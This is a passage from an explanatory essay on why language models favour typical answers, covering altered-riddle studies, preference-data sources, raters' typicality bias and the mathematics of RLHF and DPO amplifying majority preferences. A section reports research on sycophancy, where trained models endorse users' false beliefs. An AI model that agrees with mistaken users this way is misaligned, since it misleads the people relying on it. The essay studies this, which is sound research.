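The results of Malek and colleagues are slight evidence of the same thing. The reasoning models they tested mostly did better than the others on the trivial puzzles, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 36% on the set of 64, while the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53%.

Avena and colleagues, however, tested eight newer models on 20 counterintuitive probability problems and found that all but one did better with reasoning than without it. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest, at 84%. Reasoning may have helped because these problems require real calculation, whereas many items in ReasoningTrap only require the model to take a sentence at face value. Developers may also have improved how models reason by 2026. Nobody has run both sets of problems on the same models, so it is hard to choose between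 these explanations.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost certainly reasoning in the riddle study, although Fascendini and colleagues state that none of their models used extended reasoning. They left almost all settings at their defaults, and according to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons at its "high" setting unless the user chooses another, and doesn't support the "minimal" setting. Its reasoning may be why it lost only 7 points on the altered riddles when the average model lost 34.

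Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. According to Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking*, users cannot turn off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro either, and that model's score fell by half. The newer model reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, compared with 30% for the older one, so worse recall doesn't explain the difference between them.

Repeating the riddle test with reasoning on for every model, and with the models released since mid-2026, would help, but no such results seem to be available. The nearest evidence is from *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026), which varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary ones, but their accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score suggests that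 the best current models may handle short altered riddles well.

### Perhaps the question is a misquotation

These errors can be read more charitably as answers to the question the user probably meant to ask. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday has most likely misremembered the riddle, because people rarely ask how something ordinary is possible. A helpful listener might answer the riddle they meant, much as one ignores a typing error.

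This objection can explain much of the evidence. It predicts that models will do better when the trivial puzzle has new wording, because the puzzle no longer looks like a misquotation. It also predicts the result of the memorisation check, because the better a model knows a riddle, the more the altered version will look like a mistake. More generally, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reports that people and weaker models both have particular trouble with questions where a reader might reasonably infer more than the text states.

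Some test items make this reading likely. In one variant from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is that they never collide. The models answered 3/4, which is correct for the usual puzzle, where each ant picks a direction at random. One model's explanation interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which seems a sensible guess about a very strange sentence. In another variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet. The intended answer is that the dog is bald, so suggesting that the river is frozen earns no credit.

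The riddle study also gave models little chance to express doubt. The best reply to the cowboy question would probably say that three days after Friday is Monday, and add that he leaves on Friday in the usual riddle. But the instructions required one definitive answer, and the scoring rules counted a reply as wrong if it gave more than one.

Other results fit the objection less well. The golden sheep problem is a long and careful description that nobody could produce by misquoting Monty Hall, yet several models still gave the usual answer. One of the ReasoningTrap puzzles includes a statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), but a reasoning model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Malek and colleagues found that models sometimes gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle without acknowledging that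 the question was different. o1 correctly answered that the 15, 15 and 17 chameleons could all become one colour, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and never mentioned that the purple and yellow ones could simply pair off.

Jang and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They tried three versions of a hint telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions as written. The model's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%. The margins of error are six to eight points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but accuracy remained far below the 73% the model scored on the unaltered problems. Suspicion of a misquotation seems to explain some of this model's errors, but probably not most of them.

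Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that it is statistically rational to look for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle. They reply that the model has still failed to check whether the question needs one. This seems too harsh if the model has read the question correctly and made a good guess about what the user meant. But a guess that is good on average can still be wrong for someone with an unusual question. Suppose 95 out of 100 people who type the altered riddle have misremembered it. A model that always gives the stock answer will please those 95 and fail the five who meant what they wrote. It favours the common question for much the same reason that a model that is unsure how to decode a cipher can settle on a likely message.

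All these experiments use riddles, puzzles or mathematics, where the right answer is known in advance. The same mistake would be harder to catch in an open-ended question. For example, someone might ask whether two copied minds should each have a vote, and specify that the copies always think the same thoughts. A model that treats this as a question about identical twins could write several sensible paragraphs about two people who might disagree, and a reader who also missed the condition would find nothing wrong with the answer.

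## Which questions reach human raters, and why raters prefer typical answers

In preference training, a paid rater or another model usually judges the answers, and either might miss a condition in the question. If raters never see a question like the one about copied voters, the reward model scores answers to it by extrapolating from other questions, so its scores depend on what raters liked about the answers they did see.

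### Where the prompts come from

Commercial developers publish little about their preference data. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta disclosed only that it used more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, Meta gave a single total of 10 million samples that also covered supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA has described its own preference datasets much more fully, and their prompts come from quite different sources.

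Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected 10,459 prompts for the original HelpSteer dataset. A contractor, Scale AI, wrote about half of them and the rest came from templates, so they were not questions that users had brought to a chatbot. Many are office tasks, such as summarising a document or extracting facts from it, so the average prompt is long, at about 2,500 characters.

More than 95% of the prompts in HelpSteer2 came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Wang and colleagues removed prompts in languages other than English and prompts containing code, because they didn't expect their raters to be able to judge the answers. They then used a program to sort the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across topics.

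This works against the frequency effect in next-word prediction, since a topic with 50 prompts on ShareGPT can count for as much as one with 5,000. But the finished dataset has only 10,681 prompts, or about ten per topic. Any questions about copied minds would be among the ten or so on a broader topic such as philosophy of mind.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts from ShareGPT and from WildChat, a larger and more recent collection of chatbot conversations. Of the 40,476 items, 46% are "general", 22% are code, 20% are in languages other than English and 12% are science, technology and mathematics. These categories don't show what share of the requests are everyday ones, because a request for a pancake recipe and a question about personal identity would both count as general, and many people ask for help with code every day.

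Preference data therefore has a different mix of content from the web. The two later datasets are closer to a sample of what people asked ChatGPT up to April 2024, balanced by topic and difficulty. Questions that nobody thought to ask a chatbot are missing, however evenly the researchers sample the rest.

### Who rates the answers, and for how long

HelpSteer had about 200 raters and HelpSteer2 about 1,000, all in the United States. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions. Its raters needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts and experience as software engineers to judge code. The requirements were lower for general prompts, and a question about voting copies would almost certainly count as general.

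Some datasets mix specialists with other raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which each of 10,461 comparisons has four ratings: two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. MultiPref also records how long each judgement took.

A careful HelpSteer3 rater would need at least four minutes to read the average item, which has about 2,600 characters of conversation and two answers of about 1,700 characters each, or roughly 1,000 words in total. The rater then chose a verdict and justified it in 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the web but not consult a language model. These conditions seem adequate for catching a factual error or a confusing layout, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether a new argument about personal identity works, which philosophers can dispute for years.

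Other preference data comes from users who vote on answers to their own questions. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that collects such votes. It cautions that the votes may be biased towards answers that are longer, more confident, more conversational or quicker to arrive, even when the information is about equally good.

### What happens when raters disagree

At least three people rated each HelpSteer2 answer from 0 to 4. When their helpfulness scores for an answer were more than two points apart, two more people rated it. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most.

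Suppose an unusual answer gets 4, 1 and 1 from the original raters, and 4 and 1 from the extra pair. The three closest ratings are all 1s, so the answer enters the dataset as a unanimous 1, even though two of the five raters gave it full marks. (If three had given it a 4 and two a 1, it would have become a unanimous 4. The procedure favours the majority, whether or not the majority likes dull answers.)

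Finally, they dropped the items on which ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. Across all stages, including checks for careless work, the researchers and Scale AI excluded about half of all ratings. Agreement about helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the final dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was partly because the researchers had clarified the instructions.

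Filtering like this makes sense because noisy ratings can confuse a reward model, and HelpSteer2 produced very good reward models from a small number of examples. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can also differ because a question is subjective. In HelpSteer3, they again dropped items with large disagreements, reasoning that the task was probably "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. When training reward models, they also left out any item whose average verdict rounded to a tie.

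In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the individual ratings, including those that the published HelpSteer2 omits. After excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. They then read samples of these pairs and labelled the likely causes, allowing several per pair.

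| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The request was ambiguous | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
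| The model said it was unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |

Most of these causes concern presentation, ambiguity or refusals. No category covers raters who understood an argument but disagreed about how good it was. Such cases may be rare among chatbot prompts. It is also much harder to work out afterwards that a rater rejected a premise than to see that one answer is longer.

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, not from mistakes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, and the same rater might have chosen differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The sample was small and the answers drew on a user's past conversations, but the result suggests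 that some disagreement is noise, which developers are right to average out or drop.

The same filter also removes real disagreement. Suppose five raters compare three answers about the voting copies. One answer is a platitude about deep issues, one treats the copies as twins, and one starts from the purpose of a vote. Three raters put the purpose answer first, the platitude second and the twins answer last. The other two put the platitude first, the twins answer second and the purpose answer last.

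If one randomly chosen rater judges each comparison, the purpose answer beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. The platitude beats the purpose answer 40% of the time and the twins answer 100% of the time, an average of 70%. A reward model fitted to these results would therefore rank the platitude highest, although three of the five raters prefer the purpose answer to it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to ranking answers by their average win rate, a method known as a Borda count.

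Now suppose that the raters feel strongly and the developer drops every comparison that divides them. Both comparisons involving the purpose answer disappear. The only one left is the platitude against the twins answer, which the platitude wins unanimously, so the reward model learns nothing about the answer that most raters liked best. (An answer that divided raters by being rude would disappear in the same way.)

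The reward model will still score such an answer if the assistant writes one. In *Diverging Preferences*, standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. This was true even of models trained on every individual rating.

### Why familiar text might please a rater

Filtering ratings for agreement can't remove a bias that raters share. If nearly all raters slightly prefer conventional answers, their ratings will agree, and the preference will pass into the reward model as if it were a judgement of quality.

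*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons from psychology to expect such a bias. One is the mere-exposure effect. Robert Zajonc argued in 1968 that people tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Another is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. Work by Rolf Reber and colleagues, and by Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer, suggests that people judge easily processed material to be truer and better. A third is schema congruity, or how well new information fits a person's existing mental model. Zhang and colleagues expect people to accept information less critically when it fits.

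The psychology is less one-sided than this list suggests. A 1989 study by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout, which they cite on schema congruity, is best known for finding that people rated new products highest when the products differed *moderately* from what they expected. The theories also concern what a particular person has seen before, and a base model's probabilities are only a rough guide to what is familiar to an individual rater.

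### How large is the preference?

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log P(y | x) + ε(x).

Here x is the question, y is the answer, r_true is how useful the answer really is, and P(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives it. The noise term ε depends only on the question, so it cancels out of any comparison between two answers to the same question. If α is positive, the more predictable of two equally useful answers gets a higher reward, while if α is zero, predictability makes no difference to the reward.

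The standard model of such comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

For two equally useful answers, the odds that A wins are therefore e^(αd) to 1, where d is the difference between their log-probabilities.

Nobody can observe true usefulness directly, so Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, where raters had scored each answer for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to have the higher helpfulness score.

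The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

An α of 0.57 means that raters prefer an answer with odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 64% of the time, if its average surprise is one nat per token lower than the other's. Most pairs of equally correct answers differed by less than that. The published odds ratios imply that the standard deviation of the difference was about 0.6 nats per token, and raters would prefer an answer that was more predictable by that amount about 59% of the time.

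The appendix extends the test to 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets. Most of these have no separate correctness scores, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one. In another version of *Verbalized Sampling*, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% across five base models.

These checks add limited evidence. The lowest rates, between 52% and 56%, were for a set of summaries that people had compared. The margin of error is about two points, so the lowest rate is consistent with no bias. In UltraFeedback, another of the datasets, the verdicts came from GPT-4, so they aren't direct evidence of human taste. The checks also didn't control for quality, so the preferred answers may just have been better. That other version presents the same percentages as evidence that base models already agree with raters to some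 extent.

### Is it a bias or a preference for clear writing?

Two summaries can contain the same facts and no errors even though one is hard to follow. A rater who scores the clearer one higher isn't biased, but if clear text is also more predictable, this preference will appear as typicality bias in the regression.

HelpSteer (Wang et al.) used a base model's surprise as its automatic measure of coherence, counting less surprising text as more coherent. Its raters also scored coherence, and their scores had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. The regression adjusts for correctness but not for coherence, so a rater who cared only about correctness and clarity could still produce a positive α without preferring familiar text.

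Length could have a similar effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest length-related bias in human preferences, and in HelpSteer the correlation between an answer's length and its helpfulness was about 0.2. Later words in an answer are often easier to predict because they have more text before them, so a longer answer may have both a higher helpfulness score and a lower average surprise.

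Other features of the data probably make α too small. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately, so the two scores in a pair may come from different people, and this kind of noise usually weakens a measured relationship. Rerunning the regression with coherence and length included would help, and HelpSteer already contains the necessary data. α would probably be smaller, but there is no strong reason to expect it to be zero.

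A single α also implies that raters always prefer more predictable text. The 2022 paper *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* reports that quality rises with probability only up to a point and then falls. HelpSteer provides little evidence about this, because all its answers came from one 43-billion-parameter model, with settings that excluded the least likely tokens at each step. The estimates therefore describe a slope within a fairly narrow range of chatbot prose.

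Experts may prefer less predictable text, at least in fiction. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) scores passages with a model trained on experts' preferences between pieces of creative writing. The model tended to give less predictable passages slightly higher scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 for passages written by people. This effect is tiny, and the scores came from the model, not the experts themselves. But it is in the opposite direction from the HelpSteer result, so the preference for predictable text may depend on who is rating and what they are reading.

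### Per-token and whole-answer probability

The formula for the reward multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole answer, but the regression used the average per token. HelpSteer answers average about 500 characters, or roughly 120 tokens. If two answers of that length differ by 0.1 nats per token, their total log-probabilities differ by 12 nats. The regression implies that raters prefer the more predictable answer 51% of the time. Putting α = 0.57 and the 12 nats into the formula instead gives odds of about 930 to 1 in its favour, which no one has observed.

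Using 0.57 with whole-answer probabilities overstates the measured bias by a factor of about 120 for a typical HelpSteer answer. For answers of equal length, dividing α by the number of tokens corrects this and gives about 0.005. This smaller value could still matter, depending on how much the optimiser enlarges it.

No simple conversion exists for answers of different lengths. The formula implies that raters favour short answers, which tend to have a higher total probability, but on average raters slightly favour long ones. Even the direction of the relationship between probability and quality can depend on how one measures it. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) argues that the two can be positively correlated across individual texts but negatively correlated across whole collections of text.

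### Familiar style and familiar reasoning

An average over tokens is much more sensitive to style than to conclusions. Suppose a 120-token answer argues in ordinary prose that the copies should share one vote, and this conclusion makes the answer 3 nats less likely than a similar answer with a more common conclusion. Their averages differ by only 3/120, or 0.025 nats per token. With α = 0.57, the answer with the common conclusion would win 50.4% of the time. A change of style that affects every sentence could easily shift the average by twenty times as much.

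The estimates of α are therefore decent evidence that raters favour predictable prose, subject to the doubts about clarity, but not that raters punish unusual conclusions. It is harder to tell whether they punish unusual arguments, because such an argument may need unexpected wording at every step, and the regression can't separate dislike of the wording from dislike of the argument. HelpSteer is also a poor dataset for testing this, since many of its prompts ask for a summary, a rewrite or a classification.

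A better test would use pairs of answers matched for length, tone and layout, where one makes a common argument and the other makes a rare argument that specialists consider equally sound. If ordinary raters preferred the common argument, that would show a bias toward common reasoning. No published estimate of α appears to come from a test like this.

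## How preference optimisation enlarges a small preference

Raters seem to have only a mild preference for predictable text, picking the more predictable of two equally correct answers perhaps 59% of the time. The usual training objective can turn a 60% majority among raters into 98% of the model's answers, even with an accurate reward model and flawless training, because it isn't designed to match the raters' proportions.

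### The objective and its solution

In RLHF, training looks for the answer probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × KL penalty.

The reward is averaged over answers that the model itself writes. The KL penalty is the average, over the same answers, of ln P(y | x) − ln P_ref(y | x), where P is the model in training and P_ref is the reference model. An answer adds more to the penalty if the model has become much more likely to write it than the reference model was, and β sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

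This problem has an exact solution. Putting the two averages together, the quantity to maximise is β times the average of

ln [P_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)] − ln P(y | x).

Apart from a constant, the average of this expression is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a distribution proportional to P_ref × e^(r/β). A divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible model is therefore

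P_best(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) cancels out when one compares two answers to the same question. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the comparison as

ln [P_best(A) / P_best(B)] = ln [P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B) / β.

The first term on the right is A's initial advantage under the reference model. The second is the difference in reward, which a small β magnifies.

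### What an unlikely answer has to make up

Suppose the reference model is k times less likely to write B than A. For the two to end up equally likely, the right-hand side must be zero, so B needs a reward advantage of

r_B − r_A = β ln k.

With k = 1,000 and β = 0.1, this is about 0.69. In the Bradley–Terry model, B would have to win 67% of its comparisons with A to become as likely as A. If B won only 60%, training would raise its share of the two from 0.1% to about 5%, but the model would still write A most of the time.

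Typicality bias adds to the handicap. Zhang and colleagues put their formula for the reward, with its extra term α log P, into the solution above. B then needs an advantage in *true* usefulness of

(α + β) ln k,

which is about 4.6 with α = 0.57. Raters who didn't care about familiarity would have to prefer B 99% of the time.

That second figure is only an illustration, because it uses the per-token estimate of α, 0.57, and α and β must be in the same units. With the whole-answer value of about 0.005, the handicap is 0.73 instead of 4.6, and nearly all of it comes from the KL penalty. So at β = 0.1, the main obstacle for a rare answer may be that the reference model seldom writes it, and raters' preference for familiar text may add little.

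Lowering β shrinks β ln k but leaves α ln k unchanged, so weakening the penalty can't remove the raters' bias against a rare answer.

The bias also exaggerates differences between answers that are equally good. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the solution as

P_best(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(x, y)/β).

If two answers are equally useful, only the first factor matters. For example, if their reference probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, then α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 give an exponent of 6.7, and the split becomes about 94% to 6%. With α = 0.005, the split is 60.5% to 39.5% at β = 0.1, 65% to 35% at β = 0.01, and 92% to 8% at β = 0.001. Any positive α favours the answer that was already more probable, but the size of the effect in a real training run could be anything from trivial to overwhelming.

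(The neat exponent also requires the base model and the reference model to be the same. Developers usually take the reference model from after supervised fine-tuning, so text that is typical for one may be less typical for the other.)

### Majorities grow as well

Raters' preferences grow in the same way when they have nothing to do with familiarity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a group of raters who prefer one answer to another with probability p. If the reward model learns this exactly, the best possible model writes the answer with a probability proportional to

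P_ref × p^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, preference optimisation raises the ratio of the raters' preferences to the tenth power. Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often and raters split 60:40 between them. The ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5^10, or about 58, so the trained model writes the majority's choice about 98% of the time. An 80:20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, and values below 0.1 enlarge the preference even more.

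The head start and the majority can also favour different answers. Suppose the reference model usually compares the copied minds to twins (A) and rarely starts from the purpose of a vote (B), but most raters prefer B. If all answers of one kind earn the same reward, each kind behaves like a single answer in the formula. The table gives the share of B answers in the best possible model.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
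|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference writes A and B equally often; 60% of raters prefer B | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| Reference writes A 100 times as often; 60% of raters prefer B | 1.5% | 37% | 97% | almost 100% |
| Reference writes A 60% of the time; raters divide evenly | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the second row, a strong penalty keeps B rare although most raters prefer it, while a weak penalty makes B nearly universal although 40% of raters prefer A. At about β = 0.09, the model would write both equally often, but the right setting differs for every pair of answers, and a developer normally chooses one β for all of them.

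The second row also shows that preference training does not always favour the familiar. It will make a rare answer common if the reward model scores it far enough above the alternatives and the penalty is weak. Whether this happens to an unusual argument depends on whether raters like it and whether the model writes it often enough in training for the reward model to score it.

Exaggerating a majority preference can also be useful. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If 60% of raters spot a mistake and the rest miss it, the model should not make that mistake 40% of the time. But the objective cannot distinguish this case from one in which 40% of raters hold a considered view.

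Their hypothetical example about reasoning is a geometry problem. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but this problem needs coordinates. A model that has amplified the majority may try constructions again and again, while a more varied one would try coordinates within a few attempts.

### What DPO changes

DPO does without the reward model, but it comes from the same solution. Rearranging the formula for P_best gives

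r(x, y) = β ln [P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

One can therefore calculate a reward from how much more likely an answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels, and trains the model to give a high probability to the raters' verdicts.

Suppose raters divide 60:40 on two answers. For the formula to predict this at β = 0.1, the log of the preferred answer's relative probability must rise by ln(1.5)/0.1, or about 4.05 nats, which is the same factor of 58 as before. The exaggeration matches that of RLHF because the reference model, β and the ideal result are the same.

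DPO normally learns from a fixed set of answer pairs rather than from new answers the model writes. Many of these pairs have only one verdict, which the formula treats as a 100:0 split. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, however wide it already is. In practice, limited training and the influence of other pairs keep the gap finite, but this means DPO can also miss the ideal result.

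### Is collapse built into the objective?

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where the model practically ignores a minority preference. They prove this can happen even when the reward model represents raters perfectly. Suppose the reference model divides 99:1 between two answers and 80% of raters prefer the rare one. At β = 1, the best possible model still writes the rare answer only about 4% of the time. Replacing the KL penalty with similar measures doesn't solve the problem, because the reference probabilities still multiply the result.

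Xiao and colleagues tested how often this matters by comparing the probabilities of two random answers to each prompt under the reference model. With both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, one answer was often vastly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in the answers' length may be partly responsible.

This is weak evidence about opinions, because the experiment compares exact strings of words and the same opinion can still appear in other wordings. It does show that the head start in the formula can be enormous for individual answers.

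GX-Chen and colleagues go further and argue that common settings build in the collapse. One of the two causes they identify is a small β combined with unequal rewards. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one e^100 times as likely, a number with 44 digits. A reward model's scores are far too imprecise to justify such a large ratio.

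The other is equal rewards, as when a program gives 1 to every correct answer. As the last row of the table shows, the answers then keep the ratio they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. If one correct solution was 15 times as likely as another before training, it should still be 15 times as likely afterwards. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want all good answers to have a high probability. But it is a milder problem than the first, since training only preserves an existing imbalance.

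Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the imbalance grows even between equally good answers. Their analysis concerns the path that training takes, and it starts from the plain objective of maximising average reward, with no KL penalty. In their simplified model, the log of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

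p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning how far its reward is above the model's average.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer on 30% of attempts, another on 10% and a wrong one on 60%. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. The push on the common one is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the push on the rare one is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The common answer gains more because the model writes it more often, and that gain makes its next push larger.

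Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, but its speed depends on the rewards. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward rises towards the reward for a correct answer, and the advantages that drive the process shrink towards zero. A KL penalty would also pull the ratio back towards its value in the reference model. The mechanism seems real, but a training run of ordinary length could end well before one answer has displaced the others.

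In a small experiment, a model received equal rewards for reaching either of two places on a grid. There were 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. The model found both early in training, but by the end of training with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, nearly 100% of its attempts went to the place with more routes. Training could similarly favour a conclusion supported by many familiar arguments over an equally good one supported by only a few.

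### Rare answers never quite reach zero

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse, which seems to contradict the account above. The optimal solution multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β), which is always greater than zero. Any answer with nonzero probability under the reference model therefore also has nonzero probability under the best possible model.

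The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak. It also covers gibberish, since a language model gives almost any string a tiny probability. In the 80:20 example, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so a user would have to ask roughly a million times to see it. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens when generating text, which can reduce the chance to zero. Juneja and colleagues note that the result concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty approaches zero.

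Real training also doesn't reach the exact solution. It works from samples, so an answer that is rarely sampled is rarely rewarded. The penalty may also work differently from the formula. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined several ways of computing it from samples. In one of them, the penalty's effect on the model averages out to zero, so changing β should make no systematic difference. Training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics this way was often unstable. The version that GRPO made popular trained stably but pushes the model in a somewhat wrong direction, so it doesn't optimise the stated objective.

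The percentages above are therefore targets set by the objective, not forecasts of a particular model's behaviour. Two developers who report the same β may have applied quite different penalties.

### How a taste for agreement grows

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is false, is the best-studied example of a small bias growing in this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from the raters to the finished model. (They define β the other way up, as the strength of optimisation. Here it remains the strength of the penalty.)

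Their main theorem applies to any feature of an answer, so it would work equally well for "compares the copies to twins". If each answer either has the feature or lacks it, the theorem amounts to

new odds = old odds × (average of e^(r/β) with the feature) / (average of e^(r/β) without it).

Suppose the reference model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, a bias too small to notice in a few dozen ratings. This preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. The trained model would agree 23% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.1, and 93% at β = 0.05.

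The increase also depends on how often the reference model already agreed. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward difference at β = 0.1 would raise this to 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where a model is already confident of the facts.

Averaging e^(r/β) gives great weight to the highest rewards, so strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose corrections always receive a reward of 0.2, while 95% of agreeing answers receive 0 and the other 5% receive 1. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at β = 1 the share of agreement falls from 20% to 18%. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, the 5% with the highest reward dominate the average and agreement rises to 97%. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or only a lightly trained model, would wrongly expect agreement to fall.

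Whether raters' choices produce a reward for agreement depends on how strong their preferences are. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction and average them over pairs. For example, raters might choose agreement 55% of the time in nine of ten equally common pairs and 5% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the false belief there is dangerous. They favour agreement in most of the pairs, but the average log-odds is about −0.11, so an ideal reward model would favour correction on average.

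To test real reward models, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts and favoured the corrections on the rest. The model was instructed to write both kinds of answer, and it might produce a different mixture without those instructions.

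The researchers then applied the simplest form of optimisation, best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the best. Larger values of N led to more sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers had sorted the prompts using answers from a different model. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the supervised version across all the prompts.

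Raters may favour answers that agree with a mistaken belief because they hold it themselves, and this is most likely when they rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent raters. If so, a chatbot's users would be a riskier source of preference data than paid raters, but nobody has tested this directly.

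### Changing the objective

Several groups have tried to change what training aims for, instead of just tuning β.

In preference matching, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for output diversity, so that the model maximises the average of r(x, y) − ln P(y | x). The solution is P(y | x) ∝ e^{r(x, y)}, which the reference model does not influence. If raters split 60:40 between two answers, the model gives them in the same ratio.

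Without that influence, the model produced text that didn't read naturally. For OPT-1.3B, the average perplexity (e raised to the surprise per token) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and a reward model can't be relied on to score all of them low enough. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new rule only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest.

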